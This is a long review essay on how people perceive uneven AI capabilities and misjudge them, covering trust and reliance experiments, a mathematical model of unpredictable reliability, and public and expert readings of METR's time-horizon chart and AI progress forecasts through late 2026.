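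In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recounts their experiments, which showed that people were especially averse to an algorithmic forecaster after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. It also describes experiments from 2019, with tens of thousands of participants, in which consumers discounted algorithms' advice on tasks that seemed subjective, although algorithms often did these tasks better than people.

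An unbiased observer can lose a lot of trust in a tool after one error. Someone who expects the tool to succeed nine times in ten should be much more surprised by a failure than by a success. If each success would raise their estimate of the tool by one point, a failure should lower it by nine. Otherwise, they could predict which way their opinion would move on average. The 2015 result is better evidence of bias because participants rejected a forecaster that had done better than the available alternative.

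Each of these tools also did only one task. A bad forecast from a forecasting program reveals a weakness in the task its owner needs done. Users of a language model must also decide whether an error in arithmetic should affect their trust in its legal advice.

### Whether people expect an AI's skills to go together

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how people estimate an AI system's ability, run in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. In it, 203 American online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners. Two-thirds of the participants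 saw the true scores after every set.

Even with this feedback, participants expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar for both. When participants learned that a low-scoring AI had done worse overall than they expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where on average they had already been underestimating it.

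People in this experiment expected the machine's ability to vary less across topics than a person's. They did notice some of its strengths and weaknesses, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But their estimates for the four topics were still too close together.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two large benchmarks and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

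Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs, so the researchers trained a program to look for pairs that would, and used more of those as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 responses in all. People seemed to have fairly consistent ideas about which questions were related. For example, a mistake in chemistry lowered their expectations for a question about metabolism, while a correct answer about a television comedy did not affect their expectations for arithmetic. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, a small language model identified the one that did 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right.

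Mistakes changed beliefs more often than successes did. The small model estimated a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. This could be a sensible response to surprise, since people generally expected the models to do well.

Some of people's inferences were badly wrong. After Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, correctly calculated how much of an increase in income a household would spend, people expected it to solve a line of basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly answered a question that required tracking which footballers had swapped positions, but got an almost identical question wrong.

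Vafa and colleagues argue that inferring a model's ability from its results can make a stronger model worse in practice. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tests both may correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong, while the first model, given only arithmetic, will make no mistakes.

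Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. When trusting a wrong answer counted as no worse than rejecting a right one, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. When users needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca came first with 0.392.

At the 99% setting, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the answers a model got wrong. People were therefore about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. That difference is tiny, and the score doesn't account for GPT-4 giving fewer wrong answers. People who trusted both models this much would have been misled less often by GPT-4. Still, the result suggests that a stronger model's remaining mistakes were no easier to anticipate.

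### Judging machines by what people find hard

In the clock example, the observer also assumes that a task easy for people is easy for any capable system. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this "human projection" in *Human Learning about AI*. They tested this assumption with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem.

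In the experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers and another 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person, with small payments for accuracy. For each additional ten percentage points of difficulty, people lowered their estimate of a person's chance of success by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2. Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to the true 82%, but they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when its true success rate was roughly the same at every level of difficulty.

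Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their estimate for another. As predicted, they became more optimistic after success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and more pessimistic after failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. The published slopes imply that estimates differed by about 13 points between hard and easy successes, but by only about five between easy and hard failures.

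These people made inaccurate estimates, but they may not have reasoned badly. Nobody had told them that difficulty was irrelevant, and a newcomer who has to guess may have no better guide. The experiment doesn't show that a more careful person with the same information would have done better.

A field experiment with a parenting chatbot called Dewey applied the same idea to the kind of mistake rather than to difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated as equally useless. In each pair, one answer was a more understandable misreading of the question. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is no help, but advice on the best brand of baby food seems bizarre. About 450 parents saw the more reasonable errors and about 450 saw the less reasonable ones. Trust fell 75% further among parents who saw the less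 reasonable errors. When offered a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group.

Few people in either group went on to use Dewey (3.3% and 1.3%, or roughly 15 and six people). The researchers had also shown the parents only selected failures, whereas most of Dewey's answers were very useful. An ordinary user might judge the strange mistakes less harshly after seeing them among many good answers.

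The closest later test had a different result. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, cite a 2022 experiment by Papenmeier and co-authors in which people thought a program was less accurate if it failed on tasks labelled "easy". Anthis and colleagues expected such errors to put people off using AI too. Their 577 American participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

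More errors lowered the average bid from 27 to 24 to 21 cents. But people who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid only about one cent less than those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though their stated expectations of AI fell slightly more. The exception was people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, who bid about nine cents less than other participants after seeing five errors on easy diagrams.

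The average bid may not be a good test of how people react to unevenness. The new diagrams included two easy, four medium and two hard ones. A participant who understood that the tool failed on easy diagrams should have bid less for those and more for the hard ones, which would leave the average much the same. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a pattern of errors unlike their own if they can see it clearly, as they do with calculators. Participants in this experiment saw ten results arranged by difficulty, while those who judged ChatGPT from one answer had no chance to see a pattern.

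Projection also affects how people predict an AI's decisions. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people guessed what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. On average, their guesses were substantially closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. Researchers may make a related mistake, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). If a model's answers match people's in one psychological experiment, researchers may expect a match in similar experiments, as they would if the model were another group of people.

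### When people trust AI too much

People who overreact to an AI's mistakes may still start out expecting too much of it. In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, participants who got no feedback expected an AI to beat their own score by three points out of 12 and another person to beat it by 0.8. Participants who saw the true results soon lowered their estimates, but after 15 rounds of scores they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

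People also expect AI to help with tasks where it helps little. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people predicted that AI would save them an average of 68.5 seconds on short tasks. It saved 26 seconds on the difficult tasks and no measurable time on the easy ones, less than people predicted at both levels of difficulty.

Users who trust an AI assistant more tend to over-rely on it more. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 between trust and over-reliance, which was worst among users who rated their trust at nine or ten. Trust correlated negatively with under-reliance, at −0.74 to −0.90. The researchers calculated these figures from averages at each level of trust, which hides differences between individuals and makes the relationships look stronger than they would for any one user.

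The best-known evidence of harm from misjudging a model's ability is in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. They ran an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's staff at that level. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One set of consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all part of developing and marketing a new product. Another set analysed a business case by combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would fail.

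On the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was about 40% higher in quality. On the business case, 84.5% of consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). The two AI groups averaged about 65%, which is 19 percentage points lower, the same drop that MIT Sloan reports. If the groups were otherwise alike, access to GPT-4 caused at least 23% of the consultants who would have answered correctly to answer incorrectly.

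The experiment shows that skilled professionals can do worse work when they use a model on the wrong task, but it doesn't show why they relied on it. Some may have inferred from GPT-4's fluent writing that it could also weigh conflicting evidence. Others may have been short of time, or have found the answer plausible when they checked it. The 19-point loss is specific to one case designed so that a 2023 model would fail. Nobody knows how often such cases came up in the firm's work, so the loss can't be weighed against the gains to decide whether GPT-4 was worth using overall.

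### Knowing the average but not the individual task

Users in the economist Gans's mathematical model know a system's average quality, but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them. They are much like the people who estimated ChatGPT's average score correctly but were wrong about individual problems. In The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, Gans says that every technology is good at some things and bad at others, but "with AI, we don't know which is which".

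In the mathematical model, the points where a system knows the right answer lie at random along a line, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The average gap between neighbouring points is 1/λ. But the gap around a random task is 2/λ long on average, for the same reason that the walker on the uneven bridge spends most of the distance on long spans. Since the expected squared error within a gap averages one-sixth of the gap's length, users face an average error of

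(1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ).

Averaging over gaps instead gives 1/(6λ), half as much. Doubling the number of known points halves both figures, so users still face twice the average error over gaps.

Using the system on a task has a value of 1 − e/q, where e is the expected squared error on that task and q is the largest e at which the system is still worth using. Not using it has a value of zero. A user who knows only λ should therefore use the system for every task if q is at least 1/(3λ), and for none if q is lower.

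Knowing more about individual tasks can greatly help a user below this threshold. Suppose q is 1/(6λ), half the threshold. Using the system for every task would bring an average payoff of −1. A user who could see the expected error on each task would use the system for only about 35% of them, for an average payoff of about 0.18 over all tasks. Gans concludes that a more capable system and better information about its reliability increase each other's value below the threshold, but partly replace each other above it, because the system is then good enough to use without that information.

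The claim that averages understate users' risk holds if the benchmark gives narrow and wide gaps in a model's ability equal weight. It doesn't hold if the questions are a random sample of what users ask, because the average then already reflects the extra time users spend in wide gaps. Knowing where the gaps are is useful in either case.

A bigger difference from the experiments is that Gans's uninformed users know they are uninformed, so they treat all tasks alike, whereas real users guess which tasks a system will do well. Those guesses can be worse than no guess at all. When Dreyfuss and Raux's participants predicted ChatGPT's answers from how hard the problems are for humans, a flat estimate of 80% for every problem would have been more accurate.

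The Straits Times columnist concludes from the model that AI companies, which have mostly tried to improve average performance, may do better to strengthen the weakest areas or make them easier to predict. The columnist adds that mistakes do the most damage where it is hard to tell whether the AI has done a good job. Users also have the least chance of learning from experience on those tasks.

### Comparing measured and perceived unevenness

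Morris and colleagues propose comparing a model's benchmark profile with the profile its users perceive. They suggest two reasons the profiles might differ. Users may be unable to get the performance the benchmarks show, perhaps because they don't know how to write a good prompt. Or the benchmarks may not represent the work people do. In the first case, the developer should improve the product or teach its users. In the second, it should change the benchmarks.

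The experiments suggest a third reason, that users' expectations are wrong even about tasks where both the product and the test work well. People can underestimate or overestimate how much a model's performance varies between tasks. In the trivia experiment, their estimates for the four topics were closer together than the true scores. In the school mathematics experiment, they expected scores to drop by 25 points from the easiest problems to the hardest, but there was no drop.

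Comparing a model's jaggedness index J with the J that users perceive would miss some of these errors. Suppose a model has a z-score of 2 in mathematics and −2 in visual reasoning, so that J is 2. Users who believe the opposite, −2 in mathematics and 2 in visual reasoning, also perceive a J of 2, although they would give the model the wrong tasks. A useful comparison has to look at each task separately. Researchers should also ask people for predictions before they use the model, because after a few weeks they will have stopped giving it tasks they don't trust it to do well, and their impressions of its ability on those tasks will be out of date.

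### Whether experience corrects the errors

People learn from results, but slowly. Participants in the trivia experiment made most of their corrections in the first four to six sets of questions. After that, their estimates changed little, though they were still inaccurate for individual topics.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how slowly people update their beliefs about an AI assistant's ability. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. They did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every round.

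The researchers compared each change of belief with the change Bayes' rule required, given how firmly the participant held the earlier belief. Suppose someone thinks the assistant is 70% accurate, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on four earlier results. One failure should lower the estimate by 70/5, or 14 points. Participants typically changed their estimates by about half as much as they should have.

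Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When someone's final estimate in one task was ten points higher, their starting estimate in the next was three to four points higher. A person who finished the picture questions with an estimate of 85% instead of 45% would start the grammar task with an estimate 12 to 16 points higher, although the assistant was worst at grammar. Some carry-over is reasonable, because a user who doesn't know whether an assistant runs on a good model or a poor one can learn something about that from any task. Biswas and colleagues consider carry-over irrational and think users should start afresh with each task, which seems too strict. The experiment doesn't establish how much carry-over would be too much.

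People could be slow to revise their opinion of a tool and still abandon it after a few errors, as older research found, because choosing whether to use it is all or nothing. Someone who thinks a program is slightly better than a human expert needs to lower that opinion only slightly to switch to the expert.

Dreyfuss and Raux examined how people delegate after longer experience. They gave 117 participants 60 mathematics problems to assign, one at a time, to either people or an AI. People succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. Participants saw whether each choice had succeeded, and at the end chose who should do ten more problems of each kind.

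The best choice was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving every problem to the AI would produce 13.2, and giving every problem to people would produce 10.1. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% gave the AI every problem. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", those figures were 73% and 15%. Most people in both groups therefore learned where the AI was weaker, and more did so when it seemed less like a person. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

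In ordinary use, people may learn less than this. They seldom see the correct answer right away, and someone who stops giving a model one kind of task gets no further evidence of how well the model does it. A user who gave up on a model's arithmetic in 2023 would not have noticed when it improved. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a user who has learned one model's weaknesses has to check whether the next model shares them.

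### Whether telling people more helps

What people hear about a model can still affect their opinion of it after they have used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Beforehand, participants saw a page that described their model either accurately or as a stronger or weaker model from the same family. They then rated the model's intelligence on a seven-point scale before using it. The average rating was 5.46 among people whose model had been oversold and 4.79 among those whose model had been undersold.

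After three tasks, which included writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of participants' work depended on which model they actually used, not on how it was described. But how well they did had no measurable effect on how their opinion of the model changed. That change depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The description influenced frequent chatbot users as much as it did others. But funny acronyms have no correct answer, so these participants had less to learn from than people who see a mathematics problem marked right or wrong.

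Explanations help somewhat. According to *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why an aid makes errors increased people's trust in it and their reliance on it. More trust is an improvement only if the aid deserves it, so a better test is whether people accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers but recovered from only 47.5% of its wrong ones. They did better on both measures than participants given the other three kinds of support, and they were the only group that outperformed the model alone.

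Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that would tell some participants which kinds of task a model tends to fail. Users can't learn this from a general description of the model or an explanation of one answer. The experiment would also vary how easy the pattern is to notice, for instance by tying errors to unusual characters in a diagram's labels instead of to the diagram's complexity. The researchers expect a hidden pattern to put people off more than a strange one that they can see. If they are right, a developer could make an uneven model considerably more useful by publishing its weak spots, even before fixing them.

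## How erratic behaviour shapes public views of AI progress

Public debate about AI often focuses on one striking result. Some people see a model make an absurd mistake and conclude that its impressive work must be a trick. Others see a model produce a famous proof and conclude that AI will soon do most expert work. Both groups usually assume that an AI's skills go together as a person's do. Without that assumption, they could still defend the first conclusion in a narrower form and the second with different evidence.

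### The argument from failure

The argument from failure has two premises:

1. The system fails a task that a child can do.
2. Anyone who had the advanced ability it seems to show could also do the child's task.

The system therefore lacks the advanced ability, and its successes must have another source, such as memorised answers.

The second premise is roughly true of people. Someone who can prove theorems also knows to take the car to the car wash. But it doesn't hold for machines in general, as the pocket calculator shows.

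A better version of the argument leaves children out and treats the mistake as evidence of how the system reaches its answers. If someone claims that a model understands everyday errands, the car-wash question directly tests that claim. Similarly, Bhatia's puzzle-solving model failed on nearly finished boards, which showed that it had not learned the general rule its record suggested.

This version proves less than the original. Bhatia's model did solve the scrambled boards, and its failure shows only that it could not do everything a person with that record could do. Doubts about method also matter less when people can check the result separately. For example, they can confirm that a proof is valid even if the system that wrote it cannot read a clock.

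"AI does not have general intelligence," the AI researcher François Chollet told the New York Times in an April 2026 story that The Indian Express reprinted. "What it has is a lot of different skills." He had just released ARC-AGI-3, a set of hundreds of game-like puzzles without instructions. The puzzles test whether a system can work out something new. An average untrained person can solve all of them, but the leading systems of the time mastered none. Failures across hundreds of puzzles are much better evidence for his view than one viral mistake. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so the result describes only the systems of spring 2026.

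### The argument from success

The argument from success also has two premises:

1. The system has solved a mathematical problem that defeated experts for decades.
2. Anyone who can do something that hard can do most expert work, or could soon learn to.

AI will therefore soon do most expert work.

In *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalled suggesting to Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, three years earlier that an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson replied that the medal would be one more benchmark. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right.

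The blogger Scott Alexander starts from a similar idea in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Alexander argues that AI is in a sense already smart enough for most office work, because it can answer quantum physics problems that demand a higher IQ than most such work does. That inference is fair for people, but for a model it assumes that skill at hard problems carries over to easier work, which is what it needs to prove. Alexander also lists what AI still lacks, such as a grasp of its situation, and argues that these weaknesses are shrinking too. This argument is sounder, although for some of the weaknesses the evidence is Alexander's own impression. Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

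Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, offers a defence that does not need human-like skills at all. It has four steps:

1. AI can go from poor to superhuman within a few years in a field where results are easy to check.
2. AI research is such a field.
3. AI that is better than people at AI research will quickly find better ways to build AI.
4. Those methods will make AI better at nearly everything, including work that is hard to check.

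Progress in mathematics is good evidence for the first step. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem, which Patel says took 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, while an AI company is satisfied with a training method that works, even if nobody knows why.

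The second step is less secure. Patel's main example of a checkable goal is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which a computer can score exactly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the critic Cindy Wu replies that much of the work is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model cannot cheat. METR's November results support Wu's point, since its staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

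For the fourth step, Patel points to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers invented it for translation, but it also works for images and much else. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple code. Both examples show that methods can spread, but not that the gains are equally large everywhere. Patel says in the same discussion that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems but cannot do a video editor's job. So Patel now rejects the simple argument from success but expects a similar outcome for a different reason.

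### What different observers see

People also disagree because they see different results. Viral failures reach almost anyone on social media, but they are weak evidence of how often models fail. Suppose chatbots give a billion answers a day and one in a million is absurd. Users then have 1,000 absurd answers a day to post. If the failure rate falls by 90%, they still have 100, enough to fill a feed. Someone who judges AI by such posts would see no improvement.

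Record results, by contrast, can make a model look more reliable than it is. If a developer tries a model on 200 open problems and it solves five, the developer will probably announce only the five. Readers learn what the model can do at its best, but not how likely it is to solve the next problem.

Most people's own experience lies between these extremes. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, 49% used chatbots, including 24% who used them at least daily, while 60% read the AI summaries above search results (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Many Americans therefore knew AI mainly through search summaries.

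Few of them used the systems that were setting records. In the same survey, 44% used ChatGPT and only 6% used Claude, although Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month, had the longest time horizon METR had measured. Pew also asked people what type of AI came to mind first. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Fewer than one person in 200 named agents, the kind of system METR tests.

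Two people may also use different models under the same brand. Companies often reserve their strongest models or longer reasoning for paying customers, and the difference can change an answer, as it did for Grok 4.20 on the car-wash question. Pew does not separate free from paid use in its figures, so we can't tell from them how much of the public's view comes from using weaker versions.

Even heavy users disagree about how fast AI is improving. A reader named Jim told Patel that rapid progress was "not what I am seeing at all" in a job that involves using AI every day. Patel did not dispute Jim's experience, and agreed that current models are less productive because they cannot learn on the job. Staff at AI companies work with models that the public cannot yet use. Their reports may be accurate, but outsiders cannot compare them with their own experience.

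### How people read the METR chart

METR's time-horizon chart seems to avoid these partial views because it shows years of progress in one line. A New York Times story from April 2026, reprinted in The Indian Express, calls METR an obscure nonprofit of 30 people and says that no other AI data had caught the public's attention in the same way. AI companies compete for the highest score. According to the story, it is only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets.

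Each point on the chart combines tasks that a model always solves, tasks it never solves and tasks it solves only some of the time. Readers therefore see a smooth line and cannot tell from it how erratically the models behave.

The 50% threshold causes the most common misunderstanding. The New York Times story says that agents complete tasks of a given length "reliably", although the chart shows the length at which they fail half the time. In May 2026, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview prompted many alarmed posts, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph by exceeding what METR could measure. Marcus objected to the 50% threshold in response to this alarm, and also pointed out that METR's existing tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at an 80% threshold.

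METR itself had published a similar warning in January, in a list of cautions by one of the chart's creators (METR, 2026). According to the list, a 50% horizon of a certain length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. To plot a 99% line, METR would need roughly 300 very varied tasks at every length, and if 2% of them were impossible, even a perfect model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

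Many readers also applied the chart to work it does not cover. The original 2025 study predicted that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month, provided the results carried over to real software work. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many people took this to mean that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly complained that none of the social media posts they saw raised the possibility that a graph about software might not apply to the rest of cognition.

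More careful writers make a similar leap. Benjamin Todd explains that most valuable work is poorly defined and involves other people. Even getting a shelf installed, he notes, means choosing a design, hiring someone and checking the result. He then suggests that the time-horizon graph shows this is about to change. But METR's tasks were tidy. The longer ones averaged 3.2 out of 16 on its "messiness" scale, with none above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

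Horizons also vary widely between fields. According to METR's January note, they are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A single trend line therefore cannot describe progress in general, although these figures are for models from 2025 and newer ones are better at both computer use and robot control.

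Observers also treated the chart's estimates as more precise than they were. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of about 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee thinks it did much to create the impression that progress was speeding up. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to eight or 20 hours.

### Whether the chart's flaws undermine the trend

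Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes much further, arguing in January 2026 that the chart tells us almost nothing about whether AI will transform work. Witkin has three main complaints:

- **The tasks are unrealistic.** On the messier half of them, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.
- **Models may have seen the answers.** Of the 35 groups of tasks Witkin could identify in the largest part of the set, 11 had solutions on the internet.
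- **The human times are poor.** They came from about three people per task, mostly from the professional network of METR's staff, and METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work.

The complaint about pay is weaker than it sounds, because METR also paid a bonus for success and a larger one for being the fastest. On a task that takes people four hours on average, someone paid $75 an hour would earn another $75 by working an extra hour, but $300 for being the fastest. It is hard to say whether these terms would make people work too slowly or too quickly.

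The small number of people is a weakness, but ErnestScribbler found in a reanalysis that errors in the human times mostly affect the height of the line, not its slope. METR acknowledges in its January note that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, which could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Leaked answers could affect the slope, because newer models have had more chance to see them. To give an idea of the size of the problem, when METR excluded the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by the equivalent of about three months of progress at the growth rate METR reported in January. Witkin is right that an employer cannot use the chart to predict which jobs AI will take over, but it seems much too strong to say that we learn almost nothing from it.

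Marcus also warned about extrapolating the trend. A baby may double its weight in four months, but at that rate it would weigh more than a tonne before its third birthday. Few processes grow exponentially for long, and AI could run short of chips, energy or checkable tasks. So far, though, simple extrapolation has underestimated progress. METR's long-run trend pointed to month-long software tasks, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, and if that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in the autumn of 2027. The comparison is rough because the new tasks differ from the old.

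Sceptics have also misused METR's work. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. According to the New York Times story, sceptics treated this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. By early 2026 METR estimated that the tools made developers about 20% faster. Like each dot on the chart, the trial was good evidence about particular tools at a particular time.

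### Changes of mind in late 2026

Several informed observers revised their forecasts sharply in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Some observers revised their views of AI progress because of advances in mathematics and a METR report of 5 November, based on three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Zvi collects the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved the median date for a superhuman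 AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of benchmarks accelerating as they did at only about 4%.

Zvi agreed with the direction of these changes but thought many of them should have come months earlier, since the companies had already described their internal pace. Zvi also worried that some people now expected superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a serious possibility. The criticism is reasonable, because an observer who learns that a company's earlier statements were accurate should change their mind only as much as they had doubted those statements.

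Outsiders had more reason for doubt. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own index of capability, so readers have to guess how much of the report to believe. The post also summarises the sceptics' case. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research, and that each further gain would require more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of AI progress has been getting more expensive.

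Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, kept a longer forecast for similar reasons, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI could achieve many years' worth of progress with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data.

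Erdil still expects AI to advance, predicting for 2027 systems that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil's dispute with Kokotajlo and Patel is therefore mainly about steps 2 and 3 of Patel's defence: whether AI can take over AI research, and how much that would speed up progress. Neither side needs to assume that a system good at proofs must be good at everything else.

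Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, changed position on language models because of both indirect and direct evidence. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that the models could not compete with the best people at predicting political events. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) withdraws that view, partly because models had begun to solve open mathematical problems. That reason alone would be a version of the argument from success, but de Neufville also had forecasting results. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a current tournament, including first. De Neufville also noted that they could now count the letters in "strawberry".

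### What surveys ask about AI

Pollsters rarely ask people directly how capable AI is. Most of their other questions about AI concern how fast people want it to develop, how much they trust it, or what harm they expect from it. The best recent substitute is a set of forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction).

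| Subject | Who answered, and when | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future ability | LEAP panel, 20 April–11 May 2026 | When will AI succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more? | Medians: superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2037 |
| Pace | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
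| Trust in accuracy | The 2,502 of those adults who did not use chatbots | Is distrust of their accuracy a reason? | Major reason 45%, minor reason 30% |
| Worry | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June 2026 | Are you more concerned or excited about AI's growing use in daily life? | More concerned 52%, more excited 9%, equally both 37% |

The 63% figure reflects both how fast respondents believe AI is advancing and how fast they want it to advance, so it is not an estimate of speed. Someone who thinks AI is improving slowly can still want it to slow down, and someone who expects superintelligence next year may think the pace is right.

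Public worry, at least, does not seem to follow AI ability closely. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, 52% in the Pew Research Center survey, was up from 37% in 2021. But *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that it was already 51% in an earlier Pew survey, which The Next Web (2026) dates to 2024. The share hardly changed during two years in which models went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems.

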